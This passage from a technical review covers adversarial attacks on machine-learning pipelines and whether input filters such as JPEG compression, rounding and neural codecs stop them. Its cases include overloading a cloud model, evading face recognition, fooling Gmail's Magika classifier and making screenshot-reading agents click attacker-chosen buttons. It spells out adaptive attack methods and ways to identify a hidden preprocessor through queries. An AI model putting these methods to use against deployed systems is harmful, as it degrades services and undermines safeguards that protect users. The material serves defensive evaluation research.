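Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, tested twelve preprocessing settings on the same 1,000 images, against an attacker unaware of the preprocessing and against an adaptive one. In the system they attacked, a small model on a device answers if it is confident, meaning that the probabilities of its top two classes differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise it passes the image to a larger model in the cloud.

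The attacker wants to overload the cloud by lowering the small model's confidence on every image. Without an attack, 46.3% of the test images went to the cloud. PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 8/255 raised this to 99.9%. In a simulation of an already busy cloud server, perturbing half of the traffic raised the 99th-percentile response time for other users from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds.

The twelve settings were JPEG compression at three quality levels, rounding to 7, 6 or 5 bits, Gaussian noise at three strengths, a 3×3 median filter, random resizing and padding, and rounding combined with the median filter. The adaptive attack used EOT with eight draws per step for the random transformations and BPDA with the identity function for the others.

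| Test | Share of images sent to the cloud |
|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 46.3% |
| Attack, no filter | 99.9% |
| Unaware attack, JPEG at quality 50 (the best result) | 85.6% |
| Unaware attack, random resizing or rounding with median filter | 91–93% |
| Adaptive attack, any of the twelve settings | At least 99.8% |

Even the attack that did not account for preprocessing survived far better here than in the tests on screenshots. The attackers' goals probably explain much of the difference. To make a model click a chosen button, the attacker must get it to write particular digits, and almost any disturbance can prevent that. Here the attacker only needs to make the model uncertain, which degrading the image tends to do anyway.

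Filtering had the same effect when there was no attacker. The strongest settings lowered the small model's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points, from 73.1%. They also raised the share of those images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, which increased cloud work by up to 16%.

The adaptive result shows that none of these filters stops an attacker with a budget of 8/255, but not whether they increase the perturbation an attacker needs. Gu and colleagues varied the budget only for the undefended system, where PGD sent nearly every image to the cloud at 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the budget in the filter tests. A filter could have forced the attacker to use several times as much perturbation, and the result at 8/255 could still have been 99.8%.

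Their preferred defense limits each user's requests to the cloud rather than trying to clean the image. It gives authenticated users priority and can also cap total requests from everyone else. In a simulated flood, the version with the cap reduced the 99th-percentile response time for legitimate requests from 1,738 to 85 milliseconds. But it also refused 52.1% of cloud requests from legitimate users without authentication, who got the small model's answer instead.

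### When the adaptive attack is too weak

The identity worked as a backward-pass substitute in *GateDrain*, but it can fail when a transformation rebuilds its input from scratch. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, studied such a case in speech recognition. A neural audio codec is a trained network that compresses sound into entries from a series of learned codebooks. The first codebook supplies the entry closest to the encoded sound, the next supplies the entry closest to what remains, and so on:

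rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ,

where qₖ is the entry in codebook k nearest to rₖ. Like image quilting, this is a form of rounding to a fixed list, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. A codec with few codebooks discards more of both the speech and the attack.

Prescott and colleagues tested three neural codecs and the conventional formats MP3 and Opus as preprocessing for two speech recognizers. The table shows the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) for one recognizer, OpenAI's Whisper. The rate was 5.25% on clean speech without a codec. The unaware attack was PGD on Whisper alone, and the adaptive attack combined the identity substitute with EOT.

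| Codec | Unaware attack, ε = 0.001 | Identity substitute with EOT, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 59.15% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 21.87% |
| EnCodec | 10.53% | 7.10% |
| DAC | 11.07% | 7.03% |
| Mimi | 8.94% | 7.04% |

The adaptive attack, which accounted for the codec and had five times the budget, did less damage against the three neural codecs than the non-adaptive attack. This is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The adaptive tests used only 500 of the 1,000 recordings in the non-adaptive tests, but that is unlikely to explain a difference in this direction.

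The researchers therefore replaced the hard choice of a codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries eⱼ:

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − eₗ‖² / τ).

The constant τ controls how strongly the nearest entry dominates the weighted average. Suppose a codebook holds only the values 0 and 1, and τ is 0.1. The hard codec turns both 0.40 and 0.45 into 0. The weighted average turns them into 0.12 and 0.27, so the attacker can tell that raising the input brings the output closer to switching to 1. The attack gradually lowers τ so that the average approaches the hard codec's output, and the final test uses the real codec.

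This attack generally caused the highest error rates of the three. Under the unaware attack, an intermediate number of codebooks often gave the lowest error rate, so a designer might have chosen that setting. Under the new attack, that advantage largely disappeared, and error rates often stayed flat or fell as the codec used more codebooks. Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for τ throughout, so an attack tuned to each codec might raise error rates further.

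### Pipelines that the attacker cannot see

People who alter photographs of themselves so that face-recognition systems can't match them are the attackers in this setting, and they usually don't know how a given system prepares its images. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They gave the attacker the recognition network's weights but varied the face detector, which finds and crops the face, and the interpolation method used to shrink the crop to the network's input size.

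One study ran three published attacks on 3,000 celebrity photographs, using seven face detectors. When the attack and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of the altered photographs escaped a match. The detectors MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace crop faces similarly, and attacks made with one worked almost perfectly against systems that used the others. The attack that carried over worst was LowKey, when made with the detector CenterFace or MediaPipe. Its success rate fell from 100% to 22% against a system that used OpenCV's detector. The interpolation method mattered much less than the detector.

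Attackers can respond by applying EOT's averaging to whole pipelines. At each step, Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over nine versions of the image, five cropped by different detectors and four resized in different ways. The table shows the share of altered photographs that went unmatched when the system used OpenCV.

| Attack | Made with one detector (MTCNN) | Averaged over nine pipelines |
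|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 66% | 90% |
| MIM | 69% | 89% |
| TIP-IM | 84% | 90% |

Against the other detectors, success was already at least 94% and rose to at least 97%. Averaging made LowKey weaker against the detector it was designed for. The similarity between the altered photograph and an ordinary one, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.58 to −0.17, but there was still no match for any photograph.

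These figures may overstate what the attacker can do against a truly unknown pipeline. The nine versions used detectors from the same software library as the test systems, so the attacker's averaging probably included the system's own detector. The main tests also reused the face position found in the original photograph. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on photographs altered by LowKey, the crop shifted slightly and the similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attack had used the same detector.

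An operator can also reveal its pipeline by publishing it. Gmail uses a classifier called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and choose a suitable malware scanner. Magika reads only 512 bytes from each of the start, middle and end of the file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that would make Magika send malware to the wrong scanner. Google had released Magika as open-source software, and the researchers guessed that Gmail ran the same version. With Gmail's permission, they sent samples through the service and saw matching behavior, so they could compute the attack on their own copy using its weights. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika 90% of the time.

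Changes to a file's bytes don't have to be invisible to a person, so the number of altered bytes measures the attack's difficulty rather than its visibility. Nasr and colleagues then developed a defense for settings where the operator keeps a small set of secrets, as with a cryptographic key. They aimed to make the attack hard enough that Magika is no longer the weakest part of the system, and they don't claim to have stopped it. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against the defended model. Google has deployed the defense in Gmail.

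### Finding out the pipeline through queries

Gu and colleagues tested an attacker who could submit images and learn only whether each one went to the cloud. Response time could reveal this, since the cloud model took 27.4 milliseconds and the small one took 1.3. For each image, the attacker tried up to 30 random patterns of ±8/255 and stopped at the first that sent the image to the cloud. This raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 88.5%. They didn't repeat the test with a filter in place.

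A filter can hinder more refined query attacks, which make many small changes to an image and observe the resulting labels. Rounding or shrinking the image first removes many of these changes before they reach the classifier, so the attacker wastes queries on them.

The attacker can use the same property to identify the preprocessor. Suppose an image lies so close to the boundary between two labels that most small changes flip its label. The attacker guesses that the system rounds to 5 bits and submits several altered copies that 5-bit rounding would make identical to the original. If the label never flips, the guess is probably right. If it does, the attacker tries another filter. Once the attacker has identified the filter, they can search only among changes that survive it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini showed in 2023 that query attacks that first identify the preprocessor in this general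 way regain most of the effectiveness they would otherwise lose.

Resizing can even help an attacker. Some software shrinks a large picture by keeping a small share of its pixels and ignoring the rest. An attacker who edits only the pixels the software keeps can make a picture that looks ordinary at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack.

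### When a filter is worth its cost

A filter lowers accuracy on every clean input and raises it only on attacked ones, so its value depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of the inputs carries an attack, the filter reduces the total number of errors when

p · G > (1 − p) · C,

where G is the accuracy it regains on attacked inputs and C is the accuracy it loses on clean ones. The break-even share is C / (C + G). The next table applies this to the screenshot models of Ran and Zhao, assuming that tasks the model failed without an attack would also fail with one.

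| Model and filter | Accuracy lost on clean inputs | Accuracy regained on attacked inputs | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 5.0 points | 46.7 points | 9.6% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 3.4 points | 45.6 points | 6.9% |
| UGround, JPEG | 0.8 points | 49.5 points | 1.6% |
| UGround, blur | 0.6 points | 52.8 points | 1.2% |

For OS-Atlas, JPEG reduces the number of errors only if almost one screenshot in ten carries an attack not designed to withstand it, which would be a very high rate for most systems. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a click on a button the attacker chose may do far more harm than an ordinary miss, and the filters cut those clicks by at least 90%. An operator who worries mainly about copied attacks of this kind could reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy on clean screenshots, especially with UGround.

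The regained accuracy in the table would shrink or disappear against an attacker who adapts. Gu and colleagues used only standard techniques to raise the attack's success to at least 99.8% against every filter they tried, although their attacker had the small model's weights. An attack is harder without the weights, and a filter may then add some delay or extra queries. How much it adds depends on whether the attacker can query the system or guess its components.

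A good result against an unaware attacker can also lead an operator to rely on the filter too much. The practitioners' guide by Mukta and colleagues recommends 4-bit rounding for residual networks such as ResNet50 and calls filters partially effective for them. This advice is based on the 52.2% recovery rate against a one-step attack whose pixel changes were smaller than one brightness level, and the attacker didn't know about the rounding.
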